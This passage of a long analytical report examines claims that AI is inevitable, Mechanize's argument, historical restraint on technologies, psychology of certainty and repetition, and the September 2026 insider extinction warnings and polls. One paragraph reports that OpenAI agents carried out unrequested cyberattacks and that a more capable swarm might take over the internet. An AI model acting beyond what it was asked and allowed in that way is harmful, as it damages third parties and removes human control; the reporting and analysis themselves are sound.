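| Teleological naturalisation: presenting AGI as the next stage of history | Lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, followed by the "Intelligence Age" | Says that AI will bring humanity sooner to the democratic values toward which it "was already headed" |
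| Qualified acknowledgement: admitting a problem without changing the conclusion | Admits that jobs will change, but notes that nobody wishes they were a lamplighter | Lists five limits on what intelligence can do, then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 |
| Implicit indispensability: making the company seem necessary without advertising it | Uses a "we" that can mean humanity or OpenAI | Mentions Anthropic only twice |

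The second move comes closest to a claim of inevitability, but Barkett's evidence for it is mixed. Altman writes of a "path" to the Intelligence Age, and Barkett argues that a path implies a destination that exists before anyone sets out. That is a fair reading, but *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) also says that the path is paved partly with "human will". Barkett emphasizes Altman's phrase "deep learning worked", calling it a passive construction that hides the people who made it work. The verb is active, and the sentence continues "and we dedicated increasing resources to it". Amodei's remark about where humanity was headed concerns democracy, and he calls it a "statistical tendency", if not an inevitable one.

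The other moves are not equally clear in both essays. Amodei disowns the role of prophet, but Altman's supposed example of self-exemption is an ordinary admission of risk. Barkett considers a caveat empty if the claims that follow would have been just as broad without it. Amodei's five limits, such as the slow pace of physical experiments, are arguably not empty by this standard, because they lead him to predict a tenfold acceleration in biology rather than an instant solution to everything. Barkett accepts that they are a serious attempt to set bounds, but thinks they mainly make the optimism look calculated. The fourth move is the hardest to test, because a critic could have called praise for Anthropic self-promotion, and Barkett interprets Amodei's silence about the company as a subtler form of the same thing.

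Barkett chose two essays of the same kind, written a month apart by rival companies, and reasoned that rivals would normally try to sound different. Similarities between the essays may therefore come from the companies' shared position as leaders in AI. But without a comparison text from outside the industry, nobody can tell whether the moves are peculiar to AI companies, since a minister's speech in favour of a new railway, for example, might contain all four. Barkett recommends studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next, which would show how common the moves are within the industry.

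For *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) read 44 texts by or about OpenAI, including blog posts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails, podcasts and magazine articles. They argue that OpenAI presents AGI as inevitable and various disasters as likely, then offers itself as the company that can prevent the disasters. In their account, this lets OpenAI ask for regulation while influencing the rules.

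Their best example is a 2023 blog post in which Altman and two colleagues called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They wrote that stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Arguing that the measures needed to stop superintelligence are too drastic and might fail is more careful than calling it inevitable. Readers can debate whether those measures are too drastic and whether less drastic ones could slow development, but someone who remembers only the "technological path" will not see anything to debate.

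Nieborg and colleagues also argue that nobody can know a future is inevitable without knowing every possible course of action. This standard is too strict, because astronomers can predict an eclipse without listing everything people might do to prevent it. They know none of it would work. Someone who believes AI is inevitable needs similar knowledge of what drives technology.

### The strongest case for inevitability

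The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they choose now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and say that barriers can delay the stream but not stop it.

Their first argument is that inventors are replaceable. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately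 for over 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency and professional armies.

Their second argument is about competition. AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that rejected it would soon fall behind. A company might prefer AI that only assists its workers, but assisted workers can produce only a limited amount, while a competitor could keep adding machines that need no workers. Companies that automate fully would therefore win in the end.

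The third argument is that prohibitions fail when a technology has no good substitute. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which spread over the internet anyway. Americans could turn away from nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful.

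The technology writer Kevin Kelly had earlier made a similar case in *Progression of the Inevitable*, adding that trends such as Moore's law continue despite attempts to change them. A chapter by Kelly (2010) cites the psychologist Dean Simonton's study of 1,546 inventions, which examined how often several people made the same invention.

Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence of inevitability than it looks. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 264 apples would be touched by two or more men, or 42 per cent of all the apples touched, and about 368 would be touched by nobody. So duplicate discoveries can be common even while many possible discoveries go unmade. In AI, though, far more people pursue each possible discovery, and with three men per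 apple only 5 per cent of the apples would go untouched. Price's model supports the claim that somebody will build advanced AI if it is possible and enough people keep trying.

Hall and Héroult independently invented the same process for smelting aluminium, so its invention did not depend on Hall in particular. But both men were free to smelt aluminium and hoped to profit from it. Their example therefore does not show that a shared decision, such as a ban by every government, would have no effect.

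### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes the evidence from isolated civilisations. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. One common explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts, which would fit Mechanize's view that incentives determine which technologies people use. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs.

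Drago's stronger objection is that no evidence could count against Mechanize's theory, because it judges whether a technology's advantages were decisive by whether societies adopted it. For example, Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but say that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. That may be true, but to make a genuine prediction, they would have had to rate the advantages of several technologies before finding out which ones people gave up.

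Drago also cites renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. The subsidies helped to make it cheap. Mechanize could answer that it spread widely only once it was cheap, but by then political choices had already changed the incentives that supposedly determine the outcome.

The Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Drago thinks that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. But the founders say that engineers can still choose whether to hasten automation, so the objection misses their position. They do, however, treat the timing as a choice, and timing matters a great deal. If AI that can do all jobs had a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, it would have a 64 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 99 per cent chance within a century.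 If restrictions cut the yearly chance to 1 per cent, those figures would fall to 18 and 63 per cent. Such AI would still almost certainly arrive eventually, but most people now in mid-career could retire first.

### Technologies that people held back

Nuclear weapons are Mechanize's main example of an irresistible technology, and they show why the three claims need to be separated. Physicists proved that a bomb was possible, and several governments built one. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Collective choices greatly limited the bomb's spread, though they came too late to prevent it from being built. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and many countries that could build their own have chosen not to, often because of treaties, alliances or pressure from other governments.

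The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banned such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its own programme. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos whose genes he had edited, despite a broad scientific consensus against such editing. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the procedure has not become a routine treatment. In both cases somebody defied the restriction, but the technology still spread less than it might have without one.

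Other technologies disappeared mainly because they were unprofitable. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel, and its noise limited where it could fly. This fits Mechanize's argument that economics determines which technologies are used. None of these technologies had commercial benefits as large as those many people expect from AI.

How well restraint could work for AI depends partly on whether AI is more like nuclear weapons, which require scarce materials that inspectors can look for, or encryption software, which anyone can copy. Training the most advanced AI models takes large data centres full of specialised chips that few companies can make, which gives governments something to monitor. But people can copy a finished model, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train the next one. A treaty would therefore probably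 be easier to enforce on the first few companies to reach a given level of AI capability than on the many that could follow.

By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were describing the speed of AI development as something they could choose. After AI insiders called for pacing in September, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, according to The Next Web, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In 2023 Altman had co-written a blog post saying that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

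These statements do not refute Mechanize. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is about what the ten-company calculation would suggest for one company acting alone. A binding limit on every company would be a much better test of the third claim, but so far the companies have only proposed such a limit.

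### How people respond to a certain outcome

People who come to believe that AI is inevitable might accept it, resist it or give up. Psychologists have studied the first two reactions, mostly in relation to elections and laws.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people come to like an outcome more when it seems likelier. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave 288 people one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to one for George W. Bush. Republicans and Democrats both rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when the forecast favoured him, even if he was the other party's candidate, though the effect on Democrats' ratings of Bush fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no such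 pattern.

In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that their tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of changing. They disliked a large increase less when it was more likely, and found a large cut less attractive when it was less likely. The stated chance made no difference to how they felt about small changes. This suggests that people rationalise only outcomes that matter to them. But no one in either experiment read that an outcome was certain.

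Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that certainty can reverse people's reaction to a restriction. They told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely introduce the limits, and others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with students who read only the recommendation, those told the limits were definite viewed them more favourably, and those told they depended on a vote viewed them less favourably, although the second difference was only marginally significant. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects.

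The researchers repeated the test with 258 Americans and a ban on using mobile phones while driving. People who read that the ban was certain attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel. Those who read that officials might vote it down attached more importance to it, whether the chance was described as small or reasonable. Neither effect appeared when the ban applied to India, so the participants were not simply inferring from the news that a ban was a good idea.

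If the same is true of AI, calling it "almost certain" could provoke resistance by leaving a small chance of avoiding it, while calling it "certain" could encourage acceptance. The evidence for this is weak, because the groups had only about 25 and 32 people. By the rule of thumb given earlier, groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The results are also hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, in which students became more accepting as an unwelcome increase went from 20 to 80 per cent likely. The difference may be due to chance, or it may arise because a ban, unlike a fee increase, takes away a freedom.

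A law that a government has decided to introduce is also more certain than any forecast about 2030. Laurin and colleagues suggest that whether people rationalise a restriction depends on how certain they think it is, and that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent to rationalise even when they are certain. Losing one's profession to a machine could be one of them.

People seem to rationalise an outcome more once it has arrived. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) compared opinions in the days just before and after three changes took effect: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case people viewed the change more favourably afterwards. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin thinks that people look for ways to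 feel better about something as soon as it becomes real. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* notes that the strength of the effect may depend on the person and the issue. Laurin could not randomly assign people to experience these real events, but coincidence is unlikely to have moved opinion the same way all three times. The findings suggest that having transformative AI in use would do more to win people over than hearing that it is inevitable.

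No known study directly tests how people respond to the claim that AI's arrival is inevitable. The closest is *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), in which Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz studied responses to the claim that bias in AI is inescapable. They asked roughly 500 Americans with management experience whether imaginary companies should use AI for hiring or lending. Among those who first read an article arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias, recommendations to adopt AI were 0.28 standard deviations lower than among those who read no article. Another article, which argued that algorithms can be less biased than people, raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations.

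The managers did not resign themselves to biased AI, because they could still turn it down. This may be why the claim that bias is inescapable worked as a warning. Someone who says that AI itself is inevitable denies that people have this option. The articles came from *Fortune* and *Harvard Business Review* and differed in many other ways, so their claims about whether bias is inescapable may not fully explain the results.

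A direct test could give every group the same forecast, such as a 90 per cent chance of AI that can do most office work by 2035. One group would also read that this will happen whatever anyone decides, and another that laws could still prevent it. The researchers would need to ask how likely people think the outcome is, how much they would welcome it and whether they support regulation. They could also adapt the FrameWorks Institute's questions about what society can realistically change, because people who have given up on changing the outcome may still dislike AI just as much and say they support a ban.

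## Who makes the prediction: insiders and the warnings of September 2026

A claim that AI is inevitable or deadly carries more weight from someone who builds AI than from an outsider, unless the builder gains by making the claim. In September 2026, employees and heads of the leading AI companies told the public that their technology might kill everyone. Some listeners thought these insiders were admitting something that could only hurt them, while others took the warnings as advertising.

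### Knowledge and interest

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons a listener might doubt a speaker. The speaker's background may have distorted their view of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. Or the speaker may know the facts but hesitate to report them, for instance to please an audience, which they called reporting bias. Participants read a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters than when the candidate was an environmentalist addressing other environmentalists. When a pro-business politician attacks a business, listeners tend to conclude that the evidence must be strong.

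Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that arguing against one's own interest can help even a disreputable speaker persuade people. A convicted criminal who argued for more lenient courts persuaded nobody. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as a respected public official.

How far a warning ought to move a listener depends on the ratio

P(warning | the danger is real) / P(warning | the danger is not real)

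Suppose 60 per cent of insiders would speak out if AI were about to become deadly. If speaking out would lose them money and friends, perhaps only 10 per cent would do it when there was no such danger, so a warning would be six times as likely when the danger was real. If warnings help to sell the product, perhaps 50 per cent would speak out without the danger, and a warning would be only 1.2 times as likely when it was real. A listener who started by giving the danger a 10 per cent chance should move to 40 per cent in the first case, but only to 12 per cent in the second.

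Some people would sincerely warn of a danger that isn't real, and a personal sacrifice does nothing to rule out this kind of mistake. AI safety teams tend to attract people who already worry about AI, so many of their members might warn the public whether or not the worry was justified.

### What the insiders said

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives tone down their fears for the press.

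Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes replies from two Anthropic researchers who had not resigned. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

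Coxon and Hubinger were talking about different periods. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would mean about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, Hubinger stressed that current models present relatively little risk and that he was worried that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, would arrive sooner than expected. Someone who saw only "AI could kill all humans" could easily have thought he meant the chatbots people already use.

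Others soon gave similar warnings. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. As with the pro-business politician's speech, listeners can't attribute his warning to views he already held. But Christiano also announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, so he was explaining a career move at the same time.

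On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

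Amodei opened the essay with the benefits of AI. He mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early cancer. These details show that he has personal reasons to want fast progress, so his call for a slowdown sounds like it goes against his own wishes.

### What the politicians and other executives said

Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed with Amodei. The next day President Trump told reporters in Ireland that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and accepted a need for some safeguards, but gave no details of them.

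Trump's statement that these things "won't happen" was also a prediction. It was more confident than Hubinger's, and he offered no evidence for it. Listeners who discount Amodei's warning because he runs an AI company should also consider that Trump has a reason to dismiss the danger, since he wants to beat China to advanced AI. Jensen Huang has a reason too, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips. In July he urged officials not to fall for "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

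Other politicians' responses did not closely follow party lines. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but no panic, and Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action. Superville and Tang note that neither man offered concrete steps. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development. A senior defence official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

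### Why this warning spread

Coxon's argument was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with posts by two researchers who had left AI companies earlier. Jan Leike, who was more senior than Coxon, left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post complaining that safety had been neglected drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views in 48 hours.

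In a television interview carried by TPT, a public broadcaster in Minnesota, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar suggested that Coxon's warning drew attention because he was quitting the industry and no longer had "skin in the game". That fits the research on speakers' interests, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Geoffrey Hinton, who is far better known than Coxon, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The public support of colleagues who still worked at Anthropic may have mattered more, since they had more to lose by agreeing with him.

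Public opinion had also changed. Lichtenberg points out that data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton resigned. Several pollsters found that a majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Coxon was therefore criticising companies that many people already resented over electricity bills and farmland. But Sharma got little attention despite resigning just as opinion was turning, and a July letter about pacing AI development, signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, did not attract comparable attention to Coxon's criticism.

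Luck probably played a part in the size of Coxon's audience. In 2006 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and two colleagues offered unknown songs to more than 14,000 people, divided among separate online "worlds". When listeners could see what others in their world had downloaded, the hits became bigger, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Lichtenberg makes a similar point using the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it. True and false claims can both spread this way, so Coxon's enormous audience does not make him more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

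### What the polls measured

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, starting on the day Trump made his remarks. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant, and 26 per cent called it moderate. The newspaper rounded the total of 63 per cent up to "about two-thirds".

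Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. These 73 per cent did not necessarily think that AI would kill anyone, because people can be concerned about something they consider quite unlikely, and "could potentially threaten" is a very weak claim.

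Answers about what to do also varied with the options offered. *Politico*'s poll offered two positions, and 48 per cent chose the view that AI is "good enough" and development should pause, against 31 per cent who wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Many of the people who chose a pause in *Politico*'s poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if offered one, though a campaigner for a pause could still cite that poll as strong support.

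In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked Americans about the speed of AI development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

None of these figures alone shows that the warnings changed anyone's mind. That would require polls that asked the same question before and after. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This figure is not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, because YouGov asked about technology in general, and about it ending humanity rather than threatening it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain,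 2026) reports a survey that used a third wording. Of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues.

Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March. In September, 53 per cent of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 per cent thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". This is evidence against the idea that the warnings turned people against AI in general. But Coxon and Hubinger weren't talking about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful at work.

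Even a repeated question about extinction would not have isolated the effect of the warnings. Concern was already growing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported increasing worry in a June survey, and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement. The Hugging Face incident was also in the news, candidates were campaigning on data centres before the midterm elections, and Trump renamed AI in the same month. Only an experiment like the one by Hou and colleagues could have separated these causes.

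### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023 conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals that AI would end humanity. By 2026 liberals were far more concerned, while conservatives' concern had hardly changed. The table lists these results with other measures, including one from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll of 18 to 21 September.

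| Poll | View | Liberals, Democrats or Harris voters | Conservatives, Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
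| *Economist*/YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half |

The gap was 10 points in *Politico*'s poll, which counted people who called the risk only moderate. It was 24 points on whether the risks of AI are "very serious", so many Republicans may share the concern but less strongly. The gap was about as wide on whether AI is developing too fast, perhaps partly because Republicans in the AP-NORC poll cared more about competing with China.

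Republicans following their president may explain part of the split, but not all of it, because a nine-point gap on technology in general already existed in March. Conservatives also did not become less concerned between 2023 and 2026. If Trump's position had an effect, it may have been to prevent an increase like the one among liberals. But the split seems recent. Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, found in data from October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. That study covered 16 worries, such as scams and inequality, so it could have missed a disagreement about extinction.

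Conservatives may distrust the people who give the warnings. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round of research, completed before Coxon resigned, that tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. A listener who expects technology companies to lobby for rules that suit them will not take an AI executive's warning, or a call for regulation, as a statement against interest.

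People may also reject a problem because they dislike its proposed solution. In a 2014 study by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 22 per cent of Republicans agreed with scientists' forecast of rising temperatures when the proposed solution was government regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it relied on the free market. The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative news site, responded similarly to Coxon, calling his message a "pitch" for government regulation of AI at home and abroad. But dislike of regulation may matter less for AI than for climate. Engagious found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

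If this reasoning is right, Cruz should have influenced conservatives more than Amodei or Sanders did, since a Republican senator seldom gains by agreeing with either of them about regulation. An experiment could test this by attributing the same warning to each of the three men and comparing how conservatives respond.

### The warning as advertisement

Critics have long said that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies that want to be the most valuable in history need investors to believe in an extraordinary technology. Serazio writes that if AI can end civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". Axios reports a related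 criticism, that the companies want regulation to protect them from smaller competitors.

Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". This makes the argument hard to refute, because it could hold even if the speakers are sincere. Testing it would require evidence on whether the warnings make people more willing to buy AI products or invest in the companies, which the polls on fear and sincerity do not measure.

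Several facts count against the stronger charge that the speakers don't mean what they say. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Coxon says senior people express more fear in private than in public, whereas someone using fear to sell a product would do the reverse. Axios's reporters, who had spent months talking with dozens of people inside the companies, said those people sounded increasingly "spooked". Readers have to take Coxon's and the reporters' word for these conversations, but they can read the 2016 paper themselves.

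Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of them would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still has shares in OpenAI, but his post accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so it is hard to see the post as an attempt to make those shares more valuable.

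Amodei's interests are less clear. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A company in the lead can benefit from a rule that keeps its competitors behind it. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a company that was behind could also want a slowdown, because it would have time to catch up. Critics can find a selfish reason for almost any position an executive takes, so motives alone are weak grounds for judging the position.

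The sacrifices companies make are better evidence of sincerity. Superville and Tang report that David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House council on science and technology, told the executives that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators involves some sacrifice, as does the training delay that Amodei (2026) announced in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but both are small compared with what Sacks was asking for. The companies reply that if one of them stopped, a rival would take its place. Mathrubhumi quotes Coxon as saying that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". Someone who thinks this way can be sincere and still keep building.

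Sincerity can even make the speaker look worse. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that Coxon's resignation was less shocking than the replies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he took Hubinger at his word and treated the company's own estimate as a threat.

The public seems to make a similar distinction between honesty and trustworthiness. In *Politico*'s poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. Yet only 24 per cent told Quinnipiac that they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The polls used different samples, but unless those samples differed greatly, many people must believe the warnings are sincere and still distrust the people who give them, which is reasonable when those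 people keep building the technology they say could be deadly.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) accepts that nobody can know what the executives believe, but argues that it doesn't matter. In Lennard's view, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid discussing existing harms, and it came just as voters in both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

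The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such talk draws the public's concern away from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in all, published in 2025, people read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity, headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or headlines about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout.

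The samples were large enough that a substantial distraction effect would probably have shown up. The autumn polls are consistent with the result. In a Quinnipiac poll weeks after the warnings, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

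But extinction talk could displace legislative work and news coverage as well as concern. Voters can worry about two problems as easily as one, but time a legislative committee spends on superintelligence is unavailable for issues such as electricity bills, and newspapers have limited space. Lennard's argument is mainly about executives and the people who regulate them, so showing headlines to the public can't test it. Researchers would have to follow hearings, bills and news coverage before and after the warnings, and compare any changes with those for topics unrelated to AI.

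### Hearing it again

By the end of September, most Americans who followed the news had repeatedly come across the claim that AI might kill everyone. Psychologists have known since 1977 that repetition makes statements seem truer. That year, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared each time but not for new ones. Researchers call this the illusory truth effect. They usually explain it by saying that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

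A 2010 review of 51 studies found that people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation, a far larger effect than that of metaphor. Knowing the facts only partly protects people. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made people more likely to accept that a sari is a Scottish skirt, even when they had shown elsewhere that they knew what the skirt is called. The second exposure has the largest effect, and each later one adds less. In a study by Emma Henderson and colleagues, the effect fell from about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale immediately after the first exposure to 0.14 a month later.

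Most of these experiments used trivia, which few people feel strongly about. A claim that AI will end humanity matters more to readers, and they know that other people dispute it, so the effect could well be smaller. The effect should also help sceptics, since Trump's assurance that these things "won't happen" becomes more familiar each time a news programme replays it.

Repetition can also make a few speakers seem like many. In 2007 Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found that people who heard one member of a group repeat an opinion thought it was more common in the group than people who heard it once did. When dozens of outlets quote Coxon, a reader may feel that dozens of people have warned of extinction.

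The number of warnings matters only if the speakers reached their views separately. If a listener gives the danger a 5 per cent chance, and each warning is twice as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, five independent warnings should raise the estimate to 63 per cent, because the odds double five times. If four of the speakers were only repeating the fifth, the estimate should rise to about 10 per cent. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company, saw much of the same evidence and knew one another's opinions, so the right figure for their warnings is somewhere in between. Christiano's warning adds a little more because he came from outside the company and had expected things to go better.

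## How predictions act on investors and governments

Most people can do little about a prediction they hear about AI, but investors can fund the technology it describes, and governments can subsidise or restrict it. What investors and governments believe may therefore change whether the prediction comes true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton illustrated this effect with a sound bank whose customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction about technology is harder to fulfil this way, because the technology also has to work, however many people act on the prediction.

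### From promise to requirement

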